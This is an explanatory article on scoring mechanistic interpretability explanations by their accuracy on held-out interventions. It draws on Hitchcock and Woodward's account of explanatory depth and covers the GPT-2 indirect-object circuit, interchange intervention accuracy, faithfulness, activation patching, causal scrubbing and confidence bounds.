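# Accuracy on unseen interventions as a measure of how deeply a circuit explains a neural network

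## Explanations as answers to what-if questions

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the workings of its parts. The explanation is usually a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. For example, when a language model completes a sentence with the right name, researchers attribute this to some two dozen of its components. Such a claim can fit every experiment that led to it and still predict the results of new experiments poorly, so the field needs a way to grade circuits.

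One way to measure how deeply a circuit explains a network is to change something inside the network that nobody changed while looking for the circuit, and check whether the circuit correctly predicts the result. The idea comes from the philosophy of science. In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) argued that one explanation is deeper than another if it correctly answers questions about a wider range of changes to the system.

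### What makes an explanation deep

Newton's explanation of the tides is deeper than "The salt dissolved because somebody put it in water", though both are explanations. Older theories of explanation had trouble with this difference, and some had trouble telling explanations from non-explanations. In Carl Hempel's theory, the best known of them, we explain an event by deriving it from a law and the circumstances, which shows that the event was to be expected. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, repeats the philosopher Wesley Salmon's counterexample. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, and Mr Jones regularly takes them, so he fails to get pregnant. The derivation is valid but doesn't explain why Jones fails to get pregnant, because he would not have got pregnant without the pills either.

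The derivation can't answer what-if questions, which are about what the outcome would have been if some variable had been different. (Philosophers call these "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".) The gas law, by contrast, gives the pressure of a gas in a sealed container both at its actual temperature and at other temperatures it could have had. For Woodward, the law is explanatory because it gives the pressure at those other temperatures.

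Hitchcock and Woodward put every explanation into one form. An explanation states the values of some variables, X₁ = x₁ up to Xₙ = xₙ, and an explanatory generalisation, which is a formula Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ) that relates those variables to the outcome. Together, these imply the outcome's value, Y = y. The stated values must be at least approximately true of the system, and the formula must continue to hold under some interventions that would change the outcome. The formula need not be a law of nature, and it may fail for other systems of the same type.

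An intervention is a change that sets one variable of a system directly, so that any effect on the outcome runs through that variable. A barometer falls before a storm because air pressure drives both. Lowering the air pressure to lower the reading is therefore not an intervention on the reading, and an experimenter who did this would get the storm too without learning whether the reading affects storms. Woodward instead suggests picking a reading with a random number generator and nailing the dial at that value. The reading then no longer correlates with storms.

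The companion paper, Woodward and Hitchcock (2003), *Explanatory Generalizations, Part I*, sets exact conditions for an intervention on X with respect to Y, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* restates them. The intervention alone must fix the value of X, cutting X off from its usual causes. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as happens in a drug trial when patients recover because they know they got the drug. Nothing that causes the intervention may affect Y by such a route either. The intervention must also leave the other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path from X to Y.

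A generalisation is invariant under an intervention if it still holds afterwards. Its range of invariance is the set of interventions under which it holds, and its explanatory depth is the width of that range. The rule linking barometer readings to storms holds under no interventions, so it explains nothing. Generalisations that hold under some interventions explain to varying depths.

### The plant

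Hitchcock and Woodward's own small example is the height Y of a particular plant, which depends on the water X₁ and the fertiliser X₂ that it receives:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

The term U covers all the unknown influences. In an invented example, each litre of water adds 2 cm to a plant's height and each gram of fertiliser adds 0.5 cm. A plant that received 10 litres and 20 grams, with a U of 5 cm, is 20 + 10 + 5 = 35 cm tall. If we ask how tall it would have been with two litres more water and four grams less fertiliser, the equation gives a change of 2 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 2 cm, and so a height of 37 cm. U doesn't affect this change because intervening on water and fertiliser leaves it the same. If this intervention really would have produced a plant of about 37 cm, the equation is invariant under it and counts as explanatory.

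The equation is still a shallow explanation, and interventions that break it are easy to find. If someone pours the extra water on the plant on the last day of the growing season, X₁ goes up as before, but the plant hardly grows. A finer equation, with a separate variable for each week's water, would still hold under that intervention. A theory of plant physiology should hold under many more, including amounts of water at which the straight-line relation fails.

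Hitchcock and Woodward list seven ways in which a generalisation G′ can improve on a rival G:

1. G′ gives more accurate values over the same range of interventions, as when someone puts a better measurement of gravity into Galileo's law of falling bodies.
2. G′ holds over a range that contains the whole range of G and more.
3. The two ranges overlap only in part or not at all, and G′ is more accurate in the overlap or has the actual values more squarely inside its range.
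4. G′ holds for all values near the actual ones, while G holds only at scattered points.
5. G′ is less sensitive to how somebody sets the variable, as with the weekly watering.
6. G′ is less sensitive to background conditions.
7. G′ turns a background condition into a variable. Galileo's law fails on Mars. Newton's laws contain the mass and radius of the planet, so they give the right falling time there too.

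They treat the sixth as a case of the seventh, and call the seventh perhaps the most fundamental.

The fourth is based on an example that will also matter for networks. If we add the product (h − h₀)(h − h₁)…(h − hₙ) to the height h in Galileo's law, h = at², the altered law is exactly right at the heights h₀ to hₙ, where the product is zero, and wrong almost everywhere between them. An experimenter who dropped objects only from those heights would find no error in it. Hitchcock and Woodward deny that the altered law explains anything, and require an explanatory generalisation to hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values.

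### Range and accuracy

The first two items on the list, range and accuracy, are easy to confuse. Range is the set of interventions under which a generalisation holds, and accuracy is how close its answers are to the true values within that range. Hitchcock and Woodward grant that one might call accuracy a separate virtue and keep the word "depth" for range, though the two often improve together. Special relativity improves on Newton in both respects. At a hundredth of the speed of light, Newton's formula for momentum is off by about 0.005%, and relativity removes that error. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, Newton's formula gives less than half the true value, while relativity still holds.

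A theory can also explain more while describing a particular case less accurately. A theory of plant growth with many more variables might fit this particular plant less closely than the crude equation does. Hitchcock and Woodward see the same thing in economics. The older institutional school described particular firms and markets accurately but explained little, while modern industrial organisation theory explains more with less descriptive detail. They write that "explanatory depth is not one-dimensional".

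Depth is hard to score because the result depends on which test cases are used. Suppose one rule predicts the plant's height to within 1 cm for 5 to 15 litres of water but is useless outside that range, while a second is accurate only to within 4 cm but holds from 0 to 40 litres. The first rule scores better on test cases drawn from the narrow range, and the second scores better on cases drawn from the whole range. Both scores measure something correctly, but the narrow test can't show that the second rule holds over a wider range, which is what makes it deeper.

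An explanation also does not become deeper in this sense just by covering more systems. Hitchcock and Woodward imagine two neural circuits in animals, one shared by snails and humans and the other found in only one species of snail. If the generalisations about both circuits hold under the same interventions, neither explanation is deeper than the other. So finding one circuit in ten different language models would not, by itself, make it a deep explanation of any of them. New prompts do bear on depth, because changing a prompt changes the input variables of the network under study, which is an intervention.

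### Why a trained network suits the idea

Woodward points out that a doctor cannot both give a drug to a patient and withhold it from the same patient, so medicine compares groups. Researchers can test the same trained network both with and without an intervention. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, take the aim of interpretability to be causal explanation in Woodward's sense. They observe that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's variables "with perfect precision and accuracy", which is not possible with brains, economies or the weather. Neuroscientists value networks for the same reason, and *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (2026) describes them as "fully observable" and "fully malleable". *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which compares memory research in brains and in language models, adds that experimenters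 can change a model's weights, activations or context separately, and then repeat the same experiment.

Interventions on a neural network closely fit the philosophical definition. The computer scientist Judea Pearl describes the simplest intervention as replacing the equation that normally determines a variable with a fixed value and leaving every other equation unchanged. A few lines of code do this when they overwrite an activation, one of the numbers that a network computes between input and output. The activation's usual causes then no longer affect it, and it can affect later computations only through connections that the experimenter can list. Asiaee (2026) notes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that the result is deterministic for a fixed input and intervention.

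A neural network's computation is nearly deterministic on real hardware. Computers round, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces small differences between runs to the order in which parallel processors add numbers. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) measured this noise by repeating their interventions in reverse order and in batches of a different size. The quantity of interest exceeded ten times the noise in all 281 runs for components with a claimed role in the behaviour under study, but in only 111 of 268 for control components. Rounding can therefore be ignored for large effects, though it can interfere with measuring very small ones.

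Two other limits are more serious. First, an experimenter can set an activation to a value that no real input would produce, and it is unclear how much a correct answer about such a state is worth. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists these artificial states among the main risks of the method. Second, researchers can run any intervention they like, but there are too many to run them all. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. That makes 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, sets of heads to switch off, even before anyone decides what to put in their place.

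The network's own weights are already enough to answer every what-if question about it. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that such an answer gives people no understanding. Franklin-Hall (2016) raises a similar worry in philosophy. *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem* argues that Hitchcock and Woodward's account gives high-level explanations no advantage over fine-grained ones. The interesting comparisons of depth are therefore between explanations simple enough for a person to follow.

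### The indirect-object circuit

The standard example of such an explanation is a circuit in GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The model is tiny by today's standards, but researchers still use the task, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

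A network gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and Wang and colleagues used the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one as their outcome. Across 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A person can do the task in three steps: find all the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claimed that the network does something similar with 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

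Two of the classes recur throughout the literature. Name Movers (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer) act at the end of the sentence, where they attend mostly to one of the earlier names and raise its logit. S-Inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), which are slightly earlier in the network, carry information about the repeated name, the subject "John", and steer the Name Movers away from it. Other heads, still earlier in the network, detect the repetition.

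Researchers found all this by intervening, mostly in two ways. One is ablation, which replaces a component's output with something uninformative. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they replaced the output with zero, since later components may depend on its usual average. They instead used the component's average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who but keeps the information that a name belongs there. A third option is resampling, which inserts the component's output on some other input. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), recent work shows that the outcome depends on the replacement value, how the output is measured, and the sentences from which the replacement comes.

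Activation patching copies an internal activation from a run on one input into a run on another and records the change in output. Wang and colleagues mainly used a variant, path patching, in which the copied value reaches only selected later components. When they patched the path from all four S-Inhibition heads to the Name Movers with values from the three-name sentences, the Name Movers shifted weight from "Mary" towards "John", as the claimed circuit implies they should.

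The logit difference corresponds to the plant's height, and the outputs of the heads correspond to water and fertiliser. The circuit serves as the generalisation, because a researcher can run it by itself, with everything outside it ablated, and measure the logit difference. Run this way, it reached 87% of the full network's logit difference. The circuit also gives a definite answer to a what-if question about any of its own heads, which a researcher can check by making the same change in the circuit alone and in the whole network and comparing the results.

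If the network finds the right name by detecting a repeated name, then repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the network ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. They acknowledge that someone could have found these inputs without knowing the circuit.

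The first version of the explanation gave the wrong answer to another what-if question. If the Name Movers write the answer, ablating all three should ruin the network's performance, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads took over, and Wang and colleagues named them Backup Name Movers and added them to the circuit. This was an improvement of Hitchcock and Woodward's seventh kind, since it moved something from the background into the explanation. But the larger circuit was bound to do better on an ablation that had shaped it, so that ablation could no longer serve as an independent test.

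### From depth to a score

The natural response is to test an explanation on held-out interventions, meaning ones that played no part in finding, fitting or selecting it. Machine learning researchers have long tested models on held-out data, and some have begun to do the same with interventions. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026), a network builds a model of itself from the effects of changes to its own parts, and the researchers test that model on changes not yet carried out.

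Choosing which interventions to hold out is harder than it looks, because the altered version of Galileo's law has an exact counterpart in networks. Kadu and colleagues consider an upstream head with output a and a downstream head with output b, each reduced to one number. Patching the upstream head makes the downstream head recompute its output, which in the simplest case gives b = ma + c. Patching the downstream head leaves a at its normal value a₀. The term (a − a₀)(b − ma − c) is therefore zero in every experiment that patches one head at a time, but not when both heads change independently. Adding this term to any formula for the logit difference produces a second formula that agrees with the first on all single patches, including held-out ones, but can disagree with it when both heads are patched.

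The discrepancy on the link from S-Inhibition heads to Name Movers was small, which could only be established by intervening on both heads at once. With the Name Mover's output forced to a chosen value, changing the S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover's effect by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run.

Wang and colleagues met a similar problem. When they removed randomly chosen sets of heads, their circuit and the full network behaved similarly. When they searched for sets that would make the two differ, they found a gap of up to 3.09 in the logit difference, which was originally 3.56. As Asiaee insists, any score on interventions is an average over a stated mixture of inputs and interventions, and a score over a different mixture tests a different claim.

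The proposal is to measure an explanation's depth by how accurately it predicts the effects of unseen interventions. The explanation can be a circuit, or a simple algorithm together with a statement of which parts of the network carry out each step. Evaluators withhold some interventions from the people or programs that produce the explanation. They then apply each withheld intervention to both the explanation and the network, and record how often or how closely the results agree. For example, an interchange intervention sets a variable, in both the explanation and the network, to the value it takes on a second input.

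## How intervention scores are defined and calculated

A network that answers every input correctly can still give wrong answers when someone intervenes inside it. A simple example is a network for logical AND, which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only when both are 1. The obvious explanation is an algorithm that stores the first input in a variable V₁ and the second in V₂, then checks that both are 1. Testing all four possible inputs can show that the network's answers are right, but not that it stores the two inputs separately. To find that out, an experimenter has to change one stored value and leave the other alone.

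### Interchange interventions

The theory behind such experiments is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the two give matching results under matching interventions. Matching requires an alignment map, the function that says which part of the network's activations stands for which variable of the algorithm. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues give each variable its own group of activations and a rule for reading the variable's value off the group. Leftover activations stand for nothing in the algorithm. If L is the network, H the algorithm and τ the translation from one to the other, the condition is

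τ(L(x; i)) = H(τ(x); τ(i))

for every input x and every intervention i that has a translation. On the left, the experimenter intervenes in the network and translates the result. On the right, the experimenter translates first and intervenes in the algorithm. Both routes must end in the same place.

An interchange intervention is the usual way to check this. It needs two inputs, a base and a source:

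1. Run the algorithm on the source and note the value of one variable, say V₁. Run the network on the source and record the activations aligned with V₁.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, with V₁ fixed at the value from the source.
3. Run the network on the base, with the recorded activations in place of its own.
4. Compare the two outputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these comparisons in which the outputs agree.

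Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an AND network that is small enough to check by hand. It has two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂
h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1 is above zero. That sum is 0.05 when both inputs are 1 and negative for the other three input pairs, so all four outputs are correct.

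Now align h₁ with V₁ and h₂ with V₂, and interchange V₁. The algorithm answers "true" when the source's first input and the base's second input are both 1. Four of the 16 base–source pairs meet that condition:

| Base | Source | Algorithm | Network's sum | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | true | −0.05 | false |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | true | 0 | false |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | true | 0 | false |
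| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | true | 0.05 | true |

On the other 12 pairs both output "false". Interchanging V₂ also gives three disagreements, so the total is 6 out of 32, and the IIA is 26/32 = 81.25%. The disagreements occur because each hidden unit picks up a little of the other input through the small weights of 0.05, and the network gets over the threshold only with both contributions.

The score is higher than it should be. In the last row of the table, the base and the source are the same, so the network is doing its ordinary task. Every real interchange that should have produced "true" produced "false". The score is also sensitive to how the network treats zero. Four of the six disagreements are exact ties at zero, and if the network counted zero as "true", it would score 93.75%.

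Geiger and colleagues use the example to introduce a training method that adjusts a network's weights until it agrees with the algorithm under interchange interventions. A single update mainly raises the two large weights, to about 0.50 and 0.55, and brings the IIA to 100%. The network's answers to the four ordinary inputs stay the same.

An interchange inserts only values that the network produces on some input, so it avoids some, but not all, of the artificial states that worry critics of ablation. For example, the hidden units in the first row of the table hold 0.45 and 0.5, a pair that no input produces. IIA also doesn't cover interventions that set activations to values that never occur, because Geiger and colleagues' alignment map for these experiments has no entry for those values.

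For small problems, an experimenter can try every interchange. *Causal Abstraction* includes a hand-built network that compares four shapes, each of three possible kinds. It has 81 possible inputs, giving 6,561 base–source pairs for each of its two variables and 531,441 combinations when both variables change at once. The network and the algorithm agree on all of them. When the inputs are sentences, there are too many pairs to try, so researchers sample them at random.

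### Learning the alignment

The AND example assumed that each variable sits in its own hidden unit. Networks often spread a variable over many units, and a test that looks at single units will then reject a correct explanation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with another AND network, whose first layer rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees:

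h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, interchanging the first variable makes the algorithm output "true". The same interchange in the network combines h₁ = 0.60 from the source with h₂ = 0.94 from the base. These add up to 1.54, so the network outputs "false". But if the experimenter first rotates the hidden units back by 20 degrees, the two new coordinates are x₁ and x₂. Interchanging the first of these and rotating forward again gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the network outputs "true". The algorithm describes the network correctly, and the first test failed because it used the wrong alignment.

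In a real network nobody knows the rotation in advance, so distributed alignment search learns it. The experimenter picks a layer and a number of dimensions for each variable, and starts from an arbitrary rotation of that layer's activations. The program performs interchanges in the rotated coordinates, measures how far the network's outputs are from the algorithm's, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to bring them closer. The network and the algorithm stay fixed throughout. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions each variable takes up.

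The main test used a network that takes two pairs of objects and returns true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the two results. In the first layer of a 16-unit network, the learned rotation reached an IIA of 1.00. A brute-force search over groups of single units reached only 0.60, and the unit-by-unit alignment closest to the learned one reached 0.73. In the third layer, the learned rotation scored 0.50, which is chance level. All these scores were computed on the data used to train the rotation, so they show how well an alignment can fit that data but not how well it predicts the results of unseen interventions.

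IIA can also be perfect when the description of a variable is wrong. Geiger and colleagues applied the method to Google's language model BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. An algorithm with one variable for "the first word entails the second" and one for negation scored 1.00. They then searched within the dimensions assigned to entailment and found that these split almost perfectly (0.98) into a record of the first word and a record of the second. The network had stored the two words there but had not yet computed the relation between them. The same check on the equality network scored only 0.51, which indicates that its dimensions did represent equality.

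A rotation is a fairly restrictive alignment map. The next section covers proofs about how much a perfect score means when the map can take any form.

### Scores for circuits

A circuit usually comes without a separate algorithm, so researchers run the circuit by itself and compare it with the full network. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define faithfulness as

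faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A circuit scores 0 if its logit difference is the same as the fully ablated network's, and 1 if it is the same as the full network's.

A circuit's faithfulness depends on which logit difference counts as zero. Suppose the full network has a logit difference of 4 and the circuit has 3. If the fully ablated network has a difference of 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 75%. If it has 2, because the ablated parts still favour the right word on average, the faithfulness is 50%. Wang and colleagues calculated their figure of 87% for the indirect-object circuit by comparing the circuit directly with the full network, without such a zero point.

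Faithfulness can also exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out components that push the network away from the right answer. Whether this is good depends on the purpose, so Mueller and colleagues use two measures. They plot faithfulness for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. The area under the curve is larger for methods that find helpful components. The area between the curve and the line at 1 grows when a circuit performs differently from the full network, even if it performs better, so a smaller area is better. Only the second measure suits someone who wants to know how the network works, including how it makes mistakes.

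Averaging can hide large errors. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) averages the numerator and denominator of the faithfulness fraction over the whole dataset before dividing. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 2, the circuit's are 2 and 4, and the zero point is 0. Both average 3, so the faithfulness is 3/3, a perfect score, although the circuit is off by 2 on each sentence.

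A faithful circuit can still miss part of the mechanism, such as a backup component that does nothing until another component fails. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) points out that many different circuits may reach the same faithfulness, while a circuit that is also complete should be close to unique. "Completeness" has two meanings in this literature. Arora and colleagues ablate the circuit, keep everything else, and check that the behaviour disappears. Wang and colleagues remove the same set K of components from the circuit C and from the full network N, and require |F(C∖K) − F(N∖K)| to be small for every K inside the circuit, where F is the average logit difference. The second definition is much stricter, since a circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ such sets, or about 67 million.

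Activation patching has its own score. The experimenter runs a clean prompt and a corrupted one, for example with the names changed, and copies some activations from the clean run into the corrupted run. Asiaee writes the normalised recovery as

recovery = (g(patched) − g(corrupted)) / (g(clean) − g(corrupted))

where g is the logit difference, and sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. If the clean run gives 3, the corrupted run −3 and the patched run 1.5, the recovery is 4.5/6 = 75%. The cut-off keeps a few extreme prompts from dominating the average, but it also makes a patch that does harm look the same as one that does nothing.

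According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones are necessary to keep it. The Name Movers look unimportant in the second test because their backups take over.

The score also depends on how the output is measured. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that, in a patching experiment on factual recall, the last word of the subject appeared more important when the effect was measured by probability than by logit difference. Equal steps in logit difference can change probability by very different amounts. If only two words are in play, raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 moves the right word's probability from 50% to 88%, but raising it from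 2 to 4 adds only another 10 points.

### Causal scrubbing

In a circuit claim, researchers identify which components matter. They often also want to claim what each component computes. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turns such a claim into a list of changes that should make no difference if the claim is true.

In its example, a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A of the network checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D checks whether either condition holds, while the third number and part C don't matter. Under this hypothesis, the experimenter may replace A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both. The experimenter may also replace anything that supposedly doesn't matter, such as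 C's activation, with its value on a random input.

The algorithm starts at the output and works back to the inputs. For each activation, it randomly picks a replacement from those the hypothesis permits, and it makes all the replacements in the same run. After many runs, it compares the network's average loss (its error on the task) with the original loss. A score of 100% means the loss didn't change, and 0% means the loss is as high as with randomly shuffled labels.

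Redwood Research tried this on a small network that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. The researchers first claimed that three particular attention heads carry the answer to the output, and they specified what each head checks. They then made two claims about where those heads get their information. Testing the first claim with one of the other two recovered 88% or 84% of the network's performance, depending on which one was added, and testing all three together recovered 72%.

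The drop doesn't make the full hypothesis a worse explanation, because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps and so has more ways to fail. A hypothesis that claims only that the output depends on the whole input permits no swaps and always scores 100%. Scores are therefore comparable only between hypotheses that are about equally specific.

The group also tested a common account of induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B after the next A. The simple version recovered 35% of the performance of a two-layer language model. A version that let information flow through more paths recovered 86%. The researchers chose the added paths while watching the score, so the 86% measures how well the revised version fits results they had already seen.

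Causal scrubbing can pass wrong hypotheses. If two features always occur together in the dataset, it can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. A hypothesis can also score too well by leaving out components that suppress the behaviour. Even so, most explanations scored badly. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later wrote that causal scrubbing was the most reasonable metric "by a pretty large margin", and that the negative results led the group to give up interpretability research within months.

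### Every score depends on two distributions

All of these scores come from averaging over inputs and over interventions, and somebody has to choose both:

| Score | Intervention | What the experimenter averages | Perfect value |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | Interchange one or more variables | Whether algorithm and network agree | 1 |
| Faithfulness | Ablate everything outside the circuit | Logit difference, above and below the line | 1 |
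| Patching recovery | Copy clean activations into a corrupted run | Share of the lost logit difference restored | 1 |
| Causal scrubbing | Make all permitted swaps at once | Loss | 100% |

The AND network from the start of the section shows how much the score depends on the choice of interventions. The same network and explanation score 81.25% over all 32 interchanges, 75% (18/24) without the eight in which base and source are the same, and 25% on the eight for which the algorithm outputs "true". *Causal Abstraction* includes this choice in its definition of approximate abstraction, which requires a measure of similarity, a probability distribution over interventions and a way of summarising the results. The summary can be the worst case instead of an average, in which case the AND network would fail.

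Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity puts this into one formula. Let D be the distribution of inputs, Π the distribution of interventions, and Y(X, I) a score between 0 and 1 for one input X under one intervention I. The quantity of interest is

θ = the mean of Y(X, I), with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

For IIA, Y is 1 when the outputs agree and 0 otherwise. Patching recovery also fits directly, but faithfulness is a ratio of two means, so it needs adjustment first.

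An experimenter sees only a sample, and the sample mean will be somewhat off. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that each score lies between 0 and 1, says that after n independent runs the sample mean is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of θ with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and 5,000 runs, that is a margin of 0.019. To get the margin down to 0.01 takes about 18,400 runs.

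This bound holds only if the experimenter fixes n in advance. In practice people check the results as they come in and stop when they like them, which makes a lucky streak more likely to be published. Asiaee instead uses an interval that holds at every n simultaneously. The simplest version allows an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²) at the n-th look, and these probabilities add up to δ over all n. This widens the margin after 5,000 runs from 0.019 to 0.046.

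A second version recovers most of that loss. For each candidate value of θ, a hypothetical gambler bets that the scores will differ from it. If the candidate is the true value, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. The method therefore discards a candidate once the gambler has reached 20 times the starting money by betting against it. When the scores vary little, the method discards wrong candidates quickly, and this version needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs in Asiaee's experiments.

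The framework also lets an experimenter concentrate on interventions that look likely to fail. Sampling these more often would normally lower the average, so Asiaee's method corrects for it. The method draws a fixed share of the interventions from Π and the rest from the targeted distribution, then weights each result by its probability under Π divided by its probability under the mixture. The weighted average still estimates the original θ. In one comparison, however, plain sampling needed fewer runs. It took a median of 88 runs to establish that a low score was below 0.70, while a sampler that learned from earlier failures took 118. Confirming a score above 0.90 took 1,217 runs with plain sampling and 3,800 with the other sampler.

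The MNIST experiment shows the effect of changing Π. Asiaee trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and reduced its second hidden layer from 512 units to 256 or fewer. One method, variance-based pruning, removes the units whose activations vary least between images. The test runs the reduced network on one image and, with probability p, replaces each remaining unit's activation with its value on a second image. It then does the same in the full network and checks whether both networks predict the same digit.

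| Simplification to 256 units | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance-based pruning | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merging units with learned formulas | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Random pruning | 0.954 | 0.521 |

With p = 0.1, about 26 of the 256 units change, and the pruned network appears to be an almost perfect substitute for the full one. With p = 0.5, about 128 change, and the two networks disagree nearly a third of the time. A paper that reported only the first column would be accurate but would give very little information about range. One could object that a layer with half its values from a 3 and half from an 8 never occurs in normal use. That is a reason to give the second column less weight, but it needs a separate argument, because the 0.990 score doesn't show whether such states matter.

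Asiaee measured the patching recovery of indirect-object circuits of different sizes in GPT-2 small. A circuit of three Name Movers recovered 0.964 of the logit difference, and one of 13 heads recovered 0.972, each with a margin of about 0.005. The ten extra heads add little, as expected, because the clean output of a Name Mover already carries the results of the heads before it. But the larger circuit also covers what would happen if those ten heads were changed. Depth concerns such predictions, yet they add almost nothing to recovery measured this way.

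Asiaee says that tight intervals make the estimate of θ reliable but don't establish whether θ was the right thing to estimate.

### Four grades of held-out test

If a score depends on Π, it matters how far a held-out test's interventions are from those used to produce the explanation. We can sort these tests into four grades: new inputs, new values or strengths, new sites or combinations, and a new type of intervention.

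Most published tests apply the same intervention to new inputs. Arora and colleagues found circuits for subject–verb agreement in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B using 300 pairs of sentences, and scored them on 40 other pairs. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues go a little further by keeping a private test set for the indirect-object task in their benchmark, with names and objects absent from the public data, so that nobody can tune a method to it.

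*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) is a careful example of the same grade. It asks whether a model's explanation of its own answer depends on an internal record of a cue in the prompt. The researchers find a direction v in the activations that separates two cues, using four-fifths of the items, and test it on the remaining fifth. One intervention erases the component of the activation h along v. The other replaces it with the value from a run with the other cue:

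erase: h ← h − ⟨h, v⟩v
replace: h ← h + (⟨h′, v⟩ − ⟨h, v⟩)v

The brackets stand for the size of the component along v, and h′ is the activation in the other run. Neither formula has a strength setting, so the researchers can't increase the strength until the intervention works. This makes the result more trustworthy, but the test doesn't measure the effects of other strengths.

The next grade uses new values or strengths. An explanation fitted with 10% of coordinates swapped might be tested with 50% swapped, or one fitted by doubling an activation might be tested by tripling it. The MNIST figures show how large the gap can be at this grade, even though the units, images and type of intervention stay the same.

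Tests at new sites or on new combinations are harder still. An explanation that predicts the effect of patching any single head may fail when two heads change together, as the extra term in the last section showed. Wang and colleagues' completeness condition is a test of this kind, and both *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) state it as a comparison over all subsets of the circuit. Nobody can run 67 million comparisons on every prompt, so the result depends on which subsets experimenters try, as it did for the indirect-object circuit.

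The most distant test uses a different type of intervention from the one used to find the circuit. For example, researchers might find a circuit by replacing activations with their averages, then test it by resampling. The claim about the circuit isn't specific to averages, so if it is true, it should also hold under resampling. Faithfulness scores often change with the type of ablation, as the title of *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) suggests.

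The order is rough, since a new input in another language may be further from the fitting data than a slightly stronger patch. It still matches the idea of depth, because each step adds interventions that the fitting procedure had less opportunity to account for.

### What to compare a score with

How good a score of 0.95 is depends on what an uninformative explanation would score. The formulas for faithfulness, recovery and causal scrubbing use such a baseline as their zero point, but IIA does not. A network that always answers "false" would agree with the AND algorithm on 24 of the 32 interchanges, for an IIA of 75%. Counting only the 24 interchanges whose base and source differ, it would score the same as Geiger and colleagues' network.

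A random explanation of the same size is a tougher comparison. In the MNIST experiment at p = 0.1, keeping 256 units at random scored 0.954, compared with 0.990 for variance-based pruning. Most of that 0.990 therefore doesn't depend on which units are kept. The benefit of choosing them by variance is the drop in disagreements from 4.6% to 1.0%.

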